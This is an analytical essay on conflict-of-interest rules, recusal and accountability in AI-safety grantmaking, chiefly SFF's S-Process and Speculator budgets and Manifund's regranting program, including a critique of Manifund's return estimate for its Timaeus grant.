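In SFF's S-Process, the Recommenders look through the list of applicants and declare any conflicts before they start evaluating. They vote on the declared conflicts at their first meeting, and vote again if a new one comes up. A Recommender with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion and can't fund that applicant.

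Zvi Mowshowitz described these rules after serving in the 2021 round. According to his *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the core process has stayed the same since then, apart from a new preliminary evaluation of applications.

Mowshowitz noted that a recusal matters less in the S-Process than one might think, because an applicant needs only one enthusiastic Recommender rather than a majority. Suppose five evaluators give a project scores of 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, and a committee funds anything that averages at least 3. The project passes with 3.2. If one of its two supporters withdraws, the average falls to 2.75 and the project gets nothing. In the S-Process, the other supporter can still fund it from their own share of the money.

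In the 2025 round, for example, at least two Recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, but the company was still due to receive $667,000.

When a Recommender recuses, the applicant needs another Recommender who has studied the application. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a Recommender from the 2026 round complained of probably not having read a single application in full because they were so long. The head of the organization that runs SFF replied that Recommenders had to skim all 200 or so applications but form opinions on only 50. If each of the twelve Recommenders had done the minimum, the average application would have received three opinions, and a recusal would have left two. An obscure applicant might have had only one opinion, possibly from the person with the conflict.

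### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025

Recusal could have made a large difference to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations. In 2025 SFF had six Recommenders in its Main Track and three each in its Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Two of the six in the Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, came from MIRI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations for MIRI of $46,000 from the Main Track, or 0.3% of that track's total, and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, or 11% of its total. Most of this money was a matching pledge, which MIRI could collect only by raising an equal amount from other donors.

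These figures fit the conflict rules. If Bourgon and Soares withdrew, only four Main Track Recommenders could fund MIRI, while all three in the Freedom Track remained free to do so. But several other organizations also received far more from the Freedom Track:

| Organization | Main Track | Freedom Track |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $17,000 | $689,000 |
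| Encode AI | $12,000 | $504,000 |

The Main Track's other Recommenders may have preferred to fund something else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not list in its announcement who had declared a conflict or withdrawn, so readers can't tell from the amounts whether that was the reason.

In the same round, the Main Track recommended $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, more than five times what it recommended for MIRI. MIRI was to receive half of the program's money on its behalf. The four Recommenders from outside MIRI could have supplied the full $251,000. If MIRI only handled the money, its staff had little to gain, but a conflict policy should still say whether they must withdraw from such a case.

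Recusal has other gaps even when a group decides. Two Recommenders could each withdraw from their own organization's case and then favor the other's. There is no evidence that anyone did this in 2025, but recusal alone would not prevent it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets Recommenders talk to donors as much as they like outside the S-Process. A Recommender who stays silent in a meeting could therefore still praise the applicant to Jaan Tallinn in private, unless a separate rule forbids it.

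### When Speculators evaluate their own grants

Some Recommenders are also Speculators, which creates a different conflict. The S-Process round determines how a Speculator's budget changes, so a Speculator who scored their own grants as a Recommender could increase their own budget.

SFF prevents this by removing their valuations when it scores those grants. Suppose a Speculator gives $50,000 to a new institute and then joins the next round as a Recommender. SFF uses only the other Recommenders' opinions of the institute to decide how much to add to the Speculator's budget. Even without a personal tie to the institute, the Speculator has a private interest in having been right and in the larger budget that follows.

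Five people appear on both SFF's public list of Speculators and its list of 2025 Recommenders: Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman, Soares, Nell Watson and Mowshowitz. They are more than half of the nine Recommenders who let SFF publish their names. The overlap may be larger, because the other three Recommenders and more than half of the Speculators are anonymous.

A Speculator whose numbers are removed can still influence the result by defending the grant in a meeting, which may persuade the other Recommenders to value it more highly. As SFF describes it, the rule also seems to cover only the Speculator's own grants. Since Speculators share a pool of money that Tallinn sets, a Speculator could in principle gain by giving another Speculator's grant a low value.

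The Recommenders vote on conflicts only after a Speculation Grant has gone out, so their vote can't stop the grant. A Speculator approves the grant alone, as a Manifund regrantor does. MIRI had received $215,000 in Speculation Grants before the 2025 round ended, and two of the 18 named Speculators, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, are from MIRI, though other Speculators may well have made those grants.

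### What happens when a regrantor withdraws

A Manifund regrantor who withdraws can either drop the grant or ask a colleague to make it. Dropping it protects the donor from a biased decision, but the applicant may lose their only chance of funding. If Joel Becker had refused to consider Rob Long, a former housemate, Long would probably have received nothing.

Asking a colleague to decide is closer to recusal in a committee, but the colleague may not be independent. Neel Nanda could have asked Ryan Kidd to decide on the $19,000 for two researchers Nanda had supervised at MATS, but Kidd co-directs MATS, so he would have had a conflict too. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla could not have checked each other's grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, because their shared employer was working with it. Manifund had only 13 regrantors in 2025, so a regrantor might not find a colleague who understands the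 project and has no tie to it.

The colleague may also owe the regrantor a favor, or expect to need one when their own organization next raises money. A colleague loses little by approving a friend's $10,000 request, but refusing could damage a relationship that both will need next year. Two regrantors who exchange such approvals might each believe they had recused themselves properly.

Habryka's worry about committees is therefore even more serious for regrantors. A colleague who has never met the applicant will probably rely on the regrantor who has. If the colleague agrees after a ten-minute conversation, the grant appears under the name of someone with no conflict, although the regrantor with the conflict effectively made the decision. Donors would then be worse off than if that regrantor had made the grant and disclosed the tie.

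### Substitutes for recusal

The simplest substitute for recusal is to require a second regrantor's support for grants with a strong conflict. A contribution from the second regrantor's own budget is better evidence than an endorsement, because that money could have funded something else. Manifund could also choose the second regrantor, which would make it harder for friends to approve each other's requests.

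Recusal delays grants. When the program began, a member of Manifund's team thought that collaboration between grantmakers was generally good but preferred speed for grants below roughly $20,000. That threshold seems reasonable when a regrantor has only weak ties to the recipient, but it would be too high for a regrantor's own salary, because even $15,000 is a large personal gain.

Review by the host avoids the exchange of favors between regrantors, at least if the reviewer isn't a regrantor. Austin Chen, who is one, would need to leave some cases to a colleague. Manifund's staff can check a budget or ask why money is going to the regrantor's employer. They are less able to judge whether technical research is good, so their review is more useful for catching a hidden benefit than for correcting a regrantor's inflated opinion of a friend.

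Donors can also review grants themselves. Habryka explains that on Lightcone Commons, a donor who gives someone a budget for immediate grants can ask to review each grant, have staff run through a simple checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. A donor who knows about a regrantor's tie to a grantee and approves the grant anyway has little reason to complain later. But donors appoint regrantors because they lack the time or knowledge to choose grants themselves. They could reasonably review one $190,000 grant to a regrantor's own organization, but not every $5,000 grant to a former colleague.

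Outside referees can supply the technical knowledge that donors and hosts lack. EA Funds allowed a manager who had withdrawn to act as a referee, and a host could likewise treat a conflicted regrantor as one referee among several. The host should choose the others, because a regrantor will tend to suggest people who share their view of the applicant. Referees would suit Nanda's grant well, because someone who knew the field but not the researchers could have read the paper's plan and judged whether two more months of work were worth $19,000. Referees are less practical for very small grants. Two referees who each spent three hours at $100 an hour would cost $600, which is 3% of Nanda's grant but 12% of a $5,000 one.

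Capping the amount a conflicted regrantor can give requires no extra reviewer. The cap limits how much money a bad decision can lose, though it doesn't improve the regrantor's judgment. It also means that applicants with larger projects must persuade someone else to fund the rest. If Manifund had limited grants to a regrantor's own organization to $25,000, Hendrycks would have needed $165,000 from other funders for the WMDP project. Kidd set himself a similar limit when he funded only part of the analysis of AI safety organizations. A cap should apply to everything a regrantor gives to one grantee in a year, because otherwise the regrantor could divide a large grant into several small ones.

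A cap on grant size does little when a small grant can bring a large private benefit. A $20,000 grant to a regrantor's partner could pay the couple's rent for months, so a ban on such grants makes more sense than a cap.

Referral to another funder comes closest to real recusal. The regrantor explains the project, answers questions and leaves the decision to people spending different money. This became easier in some ways in 2026. Habryka has imported recent applications from Manifund into Lightcone Commons, which accepts individuals as well as organizations. The Transformative AI Fund also takes applications from individuals at any time, but its team is new. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* warns that the charity can't rely on its evaluation of the old fund when deciding whether to trust the new one.

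Referral can be slow. Lightcone Commons planned to announce its first recommendations two months after the application deadline, with later rounds about three months apart. An applicant who needs computing time next week can't wait that long, although one of the platform's direct grantors might fund them sooner. The new funder may also know the applicant just as well as the regrantor does. Habryka, Soares and Mowshowitz are both Lightcone Commons evaluators and Speculators, so sending an application from one program to the other could return it to the same people.

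The best substitute for recusal depends on the size of the grant and the strength of the tie. For a $7,200 grant to a former housemate, a cap and an honest disclosure are probably enough, because the time and delay of any further check could outweigh what it would save. Nanda's $19,000 grant justified at least one outside opinion. For a $190,000 grant to a regrantor's own organization, another funder should have made the decision, or at least put up a large part of the money.

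## Who can hold a regrantor to account

A cap or an outside referee can stop a bad grant before the host pays it. After that, donors have to rely on accountability, which means that regrantors must explain their decisions and face consequences for bad ones. Either can happen without the other. For example, a regrantor might publish a careful explanation of every grant but keep the same budget whatever readers think, or might lose a donor without learning why.

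When Manifund announced its 2025 program, it described regrantors as "directly responsible for the quality of the grant". That description identifies the regrantor as the person to blame for a bad grant, but it doesn't specify what consequences the regrantor would face.

### What each party can see and do

Five groups could hold a Manifund regrantor to account:

| Group | What they can see | What they can do |
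|---|---|---|
| Donors | The published grant and any explanation | Give more or less next time, or choose another regrantor |
| The host | The same, plus anything the regrantor says privately | Veto the grant; raise, cut or not renew the budget |
| Other regrantors | The published grant, and often the people behind it | Comment, or decline to add money |
| The public | The published grant | Comment, or warn the host |
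| Grantees and applicants | How the regrantor treated them | Complain, at some risk to future funding |

Only donors and the host can directly impose consequences on a regrantor. Donors have power in the long run because the program needs their money, but they have little power over any one grant because Manifund doesn't let them veto it. Manifund argues that the extra coordination would burden everyone involved without meaningfully improving the grants. This argument is convincing for a $2,000 travel grant, but less so for the $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks gave to a publication of the center he directs, since asking the donor would have been little work for a grant that large.

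Donors may also find it hard to judge the grants they see. Manifund designed the program for people who are less involved in AI safety than its regrantors and want to delegate to someone with expertise. Such a donor can read that a grant went to a regrantor's former student, but can't easily tell whether the student's research is good.

Choosing among regrantors takes less expertise than choosing among grants, and donors can add money to the budgets of regrantors they trust. This holds regrantors to account only if several donors do it. In 2023 one anonymous donor supplied about three quarters of the money, so regrantors depended largely on that donor's confidence and had little to fear from losing anyone else's. Donors who give to the general pool leave the choice of regrantors to Manifund.

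Manifund can refuse a grant for any reason, but it has described its role as checking that grants are legitimate under charity law. It leaves the question of how much good a grant will do to donors and regrantors, and donors have mostly delegated that question to the regrantors. For many grants, the regrantor may therefore be the only person who has seriously considered whether the project is worth the money.

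The FTX Future Fund also said it would consider conflicts of interest. In a reply to a reader of *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, leopold and Beckstead (2022) explained that regrantors could fund people they knew but had to disclose any conflict, and that the fund might reject a grant because of it. The reader, who also made grants, had worried that a ban on funding acquaintances would have blocked several of their own most promising grants. They proposed marking such grants clearly and staking more of the regrantor's reputation on them.

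That proposal would let regrantors use what they know about friends while discouraging favoritism. But it relies on reputation, so it works only if people know who the regrantors are. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private, so few people outside its staff could have thought less of them for favoring friends.

The staff still deferred to regrantors a good deal. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving much weight to the regrantor's opinion. They made the other 20%, about $6 million of the $31 million, largely because they trusted the regrantors.

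Other regrantors can't block a colleague's grant, but they can withhold their own money or criticize the grant in public. They have reason to stay polite, since they may soon want that colleague's support for another project.

Members of the public can sometimes stop a grant by raising concerns with the host. Manifund had paused two grants for this reason by the time it had made about 160, but it didn't say whether regrantors had chosen either one.

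Grantees may know things nobody else does, such as whether a regrantor kept a promise or asked for a favor, but they also have the most to lose by complaining. When a commenter suggested in 2023 that people should be able to rate how regrantors are to work with, Manifund's founder called a review site for charities one of his pet ideas. Anonymous ratings would make criticism safer, but a regrantor with only three grantees could probably guess who wrote each one. Applicants whom a regrantor passes over are in an even weaker position to complain, because they may never learn that anyone considered them.

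### Whether anyone has lost a budget

Manifund rewards regrantors mainly by giving them more to give away. Its *OpenPhil Grant Application*, from the program's early months, argued that raising the budgets of high performers would encourage good grants, shift authority to people who had done well and quantify their track record. Manifund still hopes to create "more of a feedback loop" between making good calls and having more money. The Future Fund also rewarded regrantors this way, and some of its most active ones received new budgets after spending all of their first.

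No regrantor in either program appears to have publicly lost a budget because of a bad grant or a conflict of interest, and neither host seems to have named a regrantor whose grant it refused. Beckstead and colleagues wrote, without identifying any grants, that their screening had removed some that looked harmful or inappropriate, but not many. They also thought they might have turned down some worthwhile grants out of caution.

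Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Lisa Thiergart and Aidan O'Gara, don't appear in the list of grants for that cycle on Manifund's public dashboard. Manifund had said each regrantor would get at least $100,000, so three untouched budgets would have left at least $300,000 unspent. But by mid-2026 regrantors had spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million total, leaving only about $100,000. At least some of the money therefore probably went to other people or never reached these three. They may have been too busy, changed jobs or declined the role. Nothing suggests that Manifund was punishing them, but an outsider couldn't tell if it had been.

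Budgets at the Future Fund expired after six months and Manifund runs a new cycle each year, so a host can drop a regrantor by not inviting them back, without having to discuss why. The general problem with using budgets as a sanction is that other donors don't learn about the bad grant and other regrantors don't learn what to avoid.

In 2026 Manifund wrote that it was happy with all its past regrantors and would love to have them back, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb". The name is evidently a pseudonym, and Manifund gave no reason for the exception, which may well be a joke. It is still the closest Manifund has come to saying publicly that it wouldn't want a regrantor back.

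Hendrycks is a harder test because his two grants involved some of the program's strongest conflicts of interest. Jesse Richardson criticized the $250,000 grant in a review for Manifund. Manifund's 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors still includes Hendrycks, and cites in his favor the WMDP benchmark and AI Frontiers, apparently the publication that the $250,000 grant paid for. Manifund may think both projects turned out well enough to justify the money, but any reservations it had about a director funding his own center did not visibly affect whether it wanted him back.

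The lack of punishments has reasonable explanations. Donors want regrantors to take risks, and a regrantor who loses budget for every failed project will start choosing safe ones. A host should therefore be slow to cut a budget over a failed grant, but much quicker if the regrantor hid a tie or ignored an obvious warning. Finding out which of these happened takes time that Manifund may not have had. When it applied to Open Philanthropy, it had two staff, one of whom spent about 30% of his time on a related company, and it wanted to hire someone whose job would include assessing regrantors.

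Manifund also has to raise money for the program every year, which gives it a reason to publicize successes and deal with failures quietly. SFF relies less on anyone's willingness to deliver bad news, because it uses a formula to adjust Speculators' budgets.

### The dispute over staff budgets

The most public attempt to hold a regrantor to account was a 2023 dispute over who should have a budget at all. Manifund had given budgets of $50,000 each to its founder and the engineer building its website, who had just married. Together, their budgets were about 5% of the program's $2 million.

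The commenter who objected thought the engineer seemed to have got her budget because of the relationship, and that the role gave her more power and status than her experience justified. But the commenter had no evidence of bad intentions and accepted that the engineer might have excellent judgment.

The founder defended the budgets as a way of testing their own product. The engineer wrote that she had been uncomfortable with the idea and had at first told him she didn't want a budget. She agreed that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker elsewhere. But she wrote nearly all of the site's code, and using the site herself had led her to improve the questions it asked regrantors and the way it displayed projects that still needed money. She also pointed out that her budget would otherwise have sat in a bank account.

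Critics asked why testing a website required $50,000. One suggested using $10,000 and making each grant a fifth of the size. He or she thought this would also be a good trial for new grantmakers. The founder answered that $10,000 would cover only a month or two of someone's salary, which might be a single grant. Another participant added that applicants would take questions seriously from someone with $50,000 to give, but would feel they were doing a favor by answering someone with $50.

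A smaller budget would probably have revealed most of the site's faults. It would have been less useful for the founder's other purpose, learning what it is like to decide whether a researcher gets paid for the next six months. Neither purpose explains why the engineer needed exactly as much as regrantors whom Manifund had chosen for their judgment.

The founder also said he had told the program's main donor in advance. One commenter, who wasn't fully satisfied with his answers, still thought the donor was the person with standing to object. This is a strong point in the couple's favor, because the donor was paying for most of the program, knew about the arrangement and could have complained or given the money to someone else.

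Telling the main donor about the decision doesn't entirely settle the matter, because telling a donor is different from asking for approval, and the founder didn't say how the donor responded. Smaller funders supplied the rest of the money, and he mentioned only the main one. Manifund was also inviting the public to apply for regranting budgets at the time. Because the people choosing the $50,000 regrantors had chosen themselves, those applicants had an interest in a fair selection, even though none of the money was theirs.

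The founder asked critics to judge the couple by the grants they made. By that measure the engineer has done well, because she was one of the four regrantors who funded Timaeus in August 2023, now the program's most celebrated grant. But according to Manifund, Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus first, and she and Ryan Kidd added money because of his support. Manifund also set her budget before she had made any grants, so the results can't show that the decision was fair at the time.

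In one comment thread about the dispute, readers learned how Manifund had chosen its regrantors, what the donor knew and what the engineer thought of the arrangement. There was no visible consequence, although the founder said the engineer might give part of her remaining budget to another regrantor. In 2026 Manifund again listed her as someone it would like as a regrantor, and stated beside her name that she was married to the founder.

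Public questioning also hurt people. Several participants found the original comment needlessly harsh, and one rewrote it as a milder question about how Manifund had chosen her. The original comment came from a member of the public. At a foundation with an independent board, a board member could have asked the same question privately and refused the budget if the answer was poor.

### What pay rewards

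A host can also influence regrantors through pay. The FTX Future Fund, for example, paid its regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants.

Paying regrantors by volume rewards them for spending money. That can be useful when budgets would otherwise go unspent. More than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants by mid-June 2022, despite the offer of pay. But paying by volume also penalizes a regrantor who studies ten proposals and rightly rejects them all. If the fee is a share of the money given, one $500,000 grant to a well-known organization earns as much as twenty $25,000 grants to unknown researchers, for far less work. Lightcone Commons creates a similar incentive by paying its evaluators 2% of the money donors allocate through them, though the evaluators have to attract the money first.

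Paying for quality should correct this, but someone has to measure quality. The Future Fund did so partly by whether it later decided to fund the same projects itself, so a regrantor could earn more by predicting what its staff would like. That is a good incentive if the staff's judgment is sound, but a poor one for finding projects the staff would wrongly dismiss, which was one reason for having regrantors. It also gave every regrantor a financial interest in their grantees' success with the fund, so a regrantor who recommended a former grantee to the staff might have been paid for persuading them.

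Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers. Its founder said the team had been undecided about paying them, because paying by the grant, by the hour or by commission each seemed tricky. He also suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad. Manifund decided to launch first and reconsider pay later.

Unpaid regrantors have no financial reason to make a grant they don't believe in, but they can gain influence, gratitude, a public reputation for spotting talent and perhaps a larger budget. These rewards come mostly from making grants, and rarely from finding out why a project shouldn't get one. Unpaid regranting also favors people with well-paid jobs, and a regrantor who isn't paid for the work may find it easier to justify a grant that helps their own project.

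A host can't reduce a volunteer's pay, and may hesitate to demand much of someone who is doing it a favor. Manifund now says that regrantors should ideally have at least five hours a month for the work. At $100 an hour, that would cost $6,000 a year, or 6% of a $100,000 budget. A flat fee wouldn't reward regrantors for granting more money or for grants that later succeed, and it would entitle the host to expect a written explanation of every grant, including any ties to the recipient. One commenter proposed that regrantors set their own fee, perhaps 5%, which donors could see and consider when choosing among them. But a percentage fee would again reward regrantors for granting more money.

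### Regrantors who give their own money

Since 2026 Manifund has also sought regrantors who supply some or all of their own budgets. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, many of its best regrantors have worked at AI laboratories and had good taste but little money to give. Now that some of them are wealthier, Manifund wants them to fund part of their grants themselves, an arrangement it tried with Leo Gao's microgrants program. Manifund prepares the agreements, makes the payments and handles the legal arrangements that let a charity fund individuals.

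A regrantor who supplies the whole budget is also the donor, so no other donor can object and nobody can cut the budget as a punishment. Manifund keeps its veto, but using it would offend someone who is now a customer as well as a regrantor. Self-funded regrantors would be accountable only to themselves by the standard of the 2023 dispute, in which the donor was the one with standing to complain.

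Once the regrantor has donated the money, it belongs to a charity, and every grantee still has to promise Manifold for Charity not to use it for improper private benefit. American donors can deduct these gifts from their taxable income. If the deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, other taxpayers in effect bear $17,500 of a $50,000 donation. Those taxpayers can reasonably expect the donation to serve the public rather than the donor's friends, but it is up to Manifund and the tax authorities to enforce this.

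Self-funded regrantors also have a duty to people who rely on their judgment. Manifund advertises regrantors' influence on other funders as a reason to join. It says its regrantors' published reasons for backing Timaeus were useful evidence when the group applied to larger funders. Neel Nanda's $8,000 grant for a review of AI safety research led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest, after Manifund's founder mentioned the grant in a post. A regrantor who funds a close friend with their own money and publishes an enthusiastic explanation may therefore influence how others spend much larger sums. Those funders need to know about the friendship just as much as they would if the regrantor had used a donor's money.

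Regrantors who fund part of their own budgets are still accountable to the other donors for the rest. Suppose an employee of an AI laboratory contributes $50,000 to their budget, Manifund's donors add another $50,000, and the employee gives $40,000 to a former housemate. The employee could say the grant came from their own half. But that leaves only $10,000 of their own money for the projects they would otherwise have supported, and the donors' half may end up paying for those instead. Manifund could keep the two halves in separate accounts or apply the rules for other people's money to the whole budget. The second option is simpler and harder to get around, and it barely restricts the employee, who can still fund the housemate directly, outside the program.

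## Judging regrantors by what later funders think

A host that rewards good regrantors with larger budgets needs a way to tell which grants were good. SFF uses a formula that adjusts a Speculator's budget according to how the next S-Process round values each grant. Manifund has no formula, but it cites the money its grantees later raised as evidence that its regrantors chose well. Both methods use another funder's opinion in place of results, because results can take years to appear.

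### How an impact future works

When SFF makes a Speculation Grant, it records an "impact future" for the Speculator who recommended it. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. Her budget falls to $150,000. After the next S-Process round, SFF works out how much to give back:

1. The Recommenders state how much each dollar to Beta would be worth, and software adds up the value of the first $50,000. The most valuable dollar in the whole round counts as $1 and other dollars count as less. Beta's $50,000 comes to $33,000.
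2. SFF adds up the values of all the Speculation Grants it is scoring.
3. Jaan Tallinn chooses a settlement budget, the total that will go back to Speculators.
4. SFF divides the settlement budget by the total value to get a factor, which is 3 in the example.
5. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, so her new budget is $249,000.

Alice breaks even when the amount she gets back equals the amount she gave:

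value of the grant × factor = size of the grant

The grant must therefore be worth at least $1 divided by the factor for each dollar. With a factor of 3, that is about 33 cents per dollar, or $16,700 for the full $50,000.

The factor depends on everyone else's grants. Suppose Speculators gave away $6 million and the Recommenders valued those grants at $3 million, an average of 50 cents per dollar. If Tallinn returns $6 million, the factor is 2 and a grant breaks even at 50 cents, the average. If he returns $9 million, the factor is 3 and a grant breaks even at 33 cents. When the program stays the same size, a Speculator's budget grows only if their grants are valued above the average per dollar. If all the grants became worse by the same proportion, nobody's budget would change unless Tallinn put in less. The program's growth from $4 million to about $20 million is therefore a sign of his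 confidence in it, but weak evidence of how the grants turned out.

The formula also favors small grants, because an organization's first dollars are usually its most valuable. If Beta's first $50,000 is worth 90 cents per dollar and its next $100,000 is worth 40 cents, a $50,000 grant scores 90 cents and a $150,000 grant scores 57 cents. With a bar of 60 cents, the smaller grant would raise Alice's budget and the larger one would reduce it.

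### Predicting the next panel

The score is set too soon to reflect what a grant achieved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said that Speculators could approve grants for the main round of 2026 until May 6 and that it expected to announce that round's recommendations in September. A new research group might hire someone in those four months, but it would seldom have a finding to report. The Recommenders also read the same application as the Speculator, since applicants submit one form for both. The score therefore mostly measures whether two sets of readers agree about a proposal. It is also set only once, so a Speculator gets no further credit if the project turns out to be excellent five years later.

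SFF acknowledges the incentive this creates, writing that Alice's "best strategy" for a larger budget is to make grants that the next round will value highly. She may also fund things the round is unlikely to value, but her budget will then probably shrink.

Guessing the panel's taste is not easy, because the Recommenders change each round. The S-Process also favors projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, so a Speculator can do well with an unusual project. But in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added three themed rounds, each with its own Recommenders, and Speculators can send an application to the round where it seems to have the best chance. This helps the applicant, but it also gives Speculators some choice over which panel will adjust their budgets.

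The impact future is a check on favoritism that Manifund lacks. If Alice gives $40,000 to a friend and the Recommenders think the project is worthless, she loses $40,000 of budget without anyone having to accuse her of favoritism. She can't raise the score by serving as a Recommender, because SFF removes her own numbers. The penalty is mild, though, since $40,000 is a tenth of a typical $400,000 budget and the money was never hers. The check also fails if the Recommenders also favor her friend.

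### Speculators and Recommenders in 2025

The 2025 round gives a rough idea of how often the two groups agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 88 recommendations, and 82 of them went to applicants that already had Speculation Grants, worth $7.67 million in total. In seven cases, the Speculation Grant was larger than the sum the round recommended:

| Applicant | Speculation Grant | Recommendation | Excess |
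|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $144,911 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| The Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
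| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |

The excess comes to about $590,000, or 8% of the money. The Recommenders apparently agreed with the other 92%.

That figure is too flattering, because it seems to leave out the Speculators' worst misses. The fund reported a total excess of $0.59 million, and the seven applicants above account for all of it. Any Speculation Grant to an applicant that received no recommendation would have added to the total, so either there were no such grants or the fund didn't count them. The second explanation is much more likely, because nearly every application that Recommenders evaluate has a Speculation Grant, and in 2026 about 200 applications led to only 115 recommendations. If 60 applicants in 2025 had each received $30,000 from a Speculator and nothing from the round, the true excess would have been about $2.4 million, or a quarter of the money.

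The excess doesn't show who lost budget, either. The Recommenders wanted to fund almost all of Payor's $210,000, so that grant may have scored well. A Speculator can also lose budget on a grant the Recommenders fully supported. If the bar is 50 cents per dollar and the Recommenders value a project at 40 cents, they may still fund it, but the Speculator's budget shrinks. The fund did not publish the settlements with its recommendations.

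Speculation Grants are also the normal way into the round, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Of the 82 grants, 43 were for $40,000 or less, and some were much smaller than the funding that followed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received $20,000 from Speculators and a recommendation of $754,000. The Future Society, which works on AI policy, received $10,000 and then $336,000. A Speculator who gives $10,000 to an established organization is probably doing it to get the organization into the round. This is a fairly safe way to gain budget, but the gain is small. With a factor of 3, a $10,000 grant can bring a net gain of at most $20,000.

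Because applications usually need a Speculation Grant to enter the round, SFF also has almost nothing to compare the Speculators' choices with. To find out whether Speculators choose well, SFF would need to know what the Recommenders think of applicants the Speculators turned down. Recommenders can add such applicants to the round but rarely do, and a Speculator loses nothing by passing over an excellent one. More than 95% of evaluated applications have a Speculation Grant, but this is because of the entry rule and is not evidence of the Speculators' skill.

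SFF subtracts each Speculation Grant from the later recommendation. In the other 75 cases, the Speculators therefore changed when the money arrived, and often whether the round considered the applicant at all, but not the final total. They increased the total only where they gave more than the Recommenders wanted. The formula tends to penalize those grants, whether the Speculator was careless or had noticed something the Recommenders missed.

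### Timaeus and the $7.6 million stake

In the 2023 update that announced the Timaeus grant, Manifund raised the budgets of two of the regrantors who funded it, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, by $50,000 each for the "excellent regrants" they had started. There were no results to judge yet. Three years later, Manifund could cite a great deal of follow-on funding.

The founders of Timaeus asked for six months of funding to test developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Four regrantors gave them $143,000 in August 2023, and SFF gave $455,000 that fall. Coefficient Giving added $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025, and then gave $160 million to Resolution, which Timaeus had agreed to join.

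Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. It treats the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 as a single funding round. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the amount it raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting since the program began.

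The arithmetic is correct, but it treats a grant like a sale. Investors' shares are worth what someone will pay for them, and nobody has offered $7.6 million for the regrantors' part in Timaeus. Coefficient Giving's $160 million is the cost of Resolution's future research rather than the value of past research. If Resolution spent it all and discovered nothing, the 2023 grant would still show a 53-fold return. Coefficient Giving's grant does show that a large funder with a professional staff thought highly of the team.

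The start-up comparison also leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. Start-ups usually do this by issuing new shares, which reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of the next three years, the regrantors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original fraction. Their stake would then be worth $3.9 million, less than the cost of the program. Manifund's claim holds only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% a year, or if the founders sold their own shares instead of issuing new ones.

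Manifund's 20% figure is a cautious guess. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute, but Manifund reduced Timaeus's share in case one founder, Geoffrey Irving, deserved much of the credit. If Timaeus deserves less than 14% of the credit, the stake is worth less than $5.2 million.

Other donors could claim the same return. By Manifund's method, SFF's $455,000 would now be worth about $24 million, more than the combined budget of all SFF's Speculators. Each program could say that a single grant to Timaeus had paid for everything else it did. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the program's grant.

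The regrantors were probably responsible for only part of the $7.6 million. When Timaeus's founders posted their proposal on Manifund, they had already applied to SFF and to another funder, Lightspeed. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. If there was at least a 50% chance of that, the regrantors deserve credit for at most half of the $7.6 million, plus the value of starting sooner.

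The main benefit may have been an earlier start. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, said the money let the team begin months sooner. Kidd wrote that they needed more funds within a week to hire another research assistant. The post uses the 53-fold return to argue for donating early, but Manifund treats 2023 as one funding round, so a donor who gave that December would have earned the same return as one who gave in August.

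### Followers and friends

Follow-on funding is better evidence when the later funder judges the work independently. Hoogland told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support had played a significant role in getting money from SFF and others. This was good for Timaeus, but it makes SFF's grant weaker evidence that the regrantors were right. An evaluator who couldn't follow the mathematics might have trusted Hubinger, in which case SFF's decision partly reflected his opinion.

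Similarly, two of the four regrantors, Kidd and Rachel Weinberg, added money partly because of Hubinger's support. Kidd admitted that he didn't fully understand the research direction.

Hubinger also had the closest known tie to the grantee, because he had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Kidd mentioned this in his explanation, along with his own tie through MATS. Manifund didn't mention the mentorship in its 2023 update, but Richardson described it in 2025 as a reason the grant was a good use of regranting. Neither account includes a tie between Hoogland and either Weinberg or Abramovitch. In the form on Abramovitch's more recent grants, regrantors are asked to disclose any "romantic, professional, financial, housemate, or familial relationships" with the recipient. A mentor's tie to a former student seems to count as professional.

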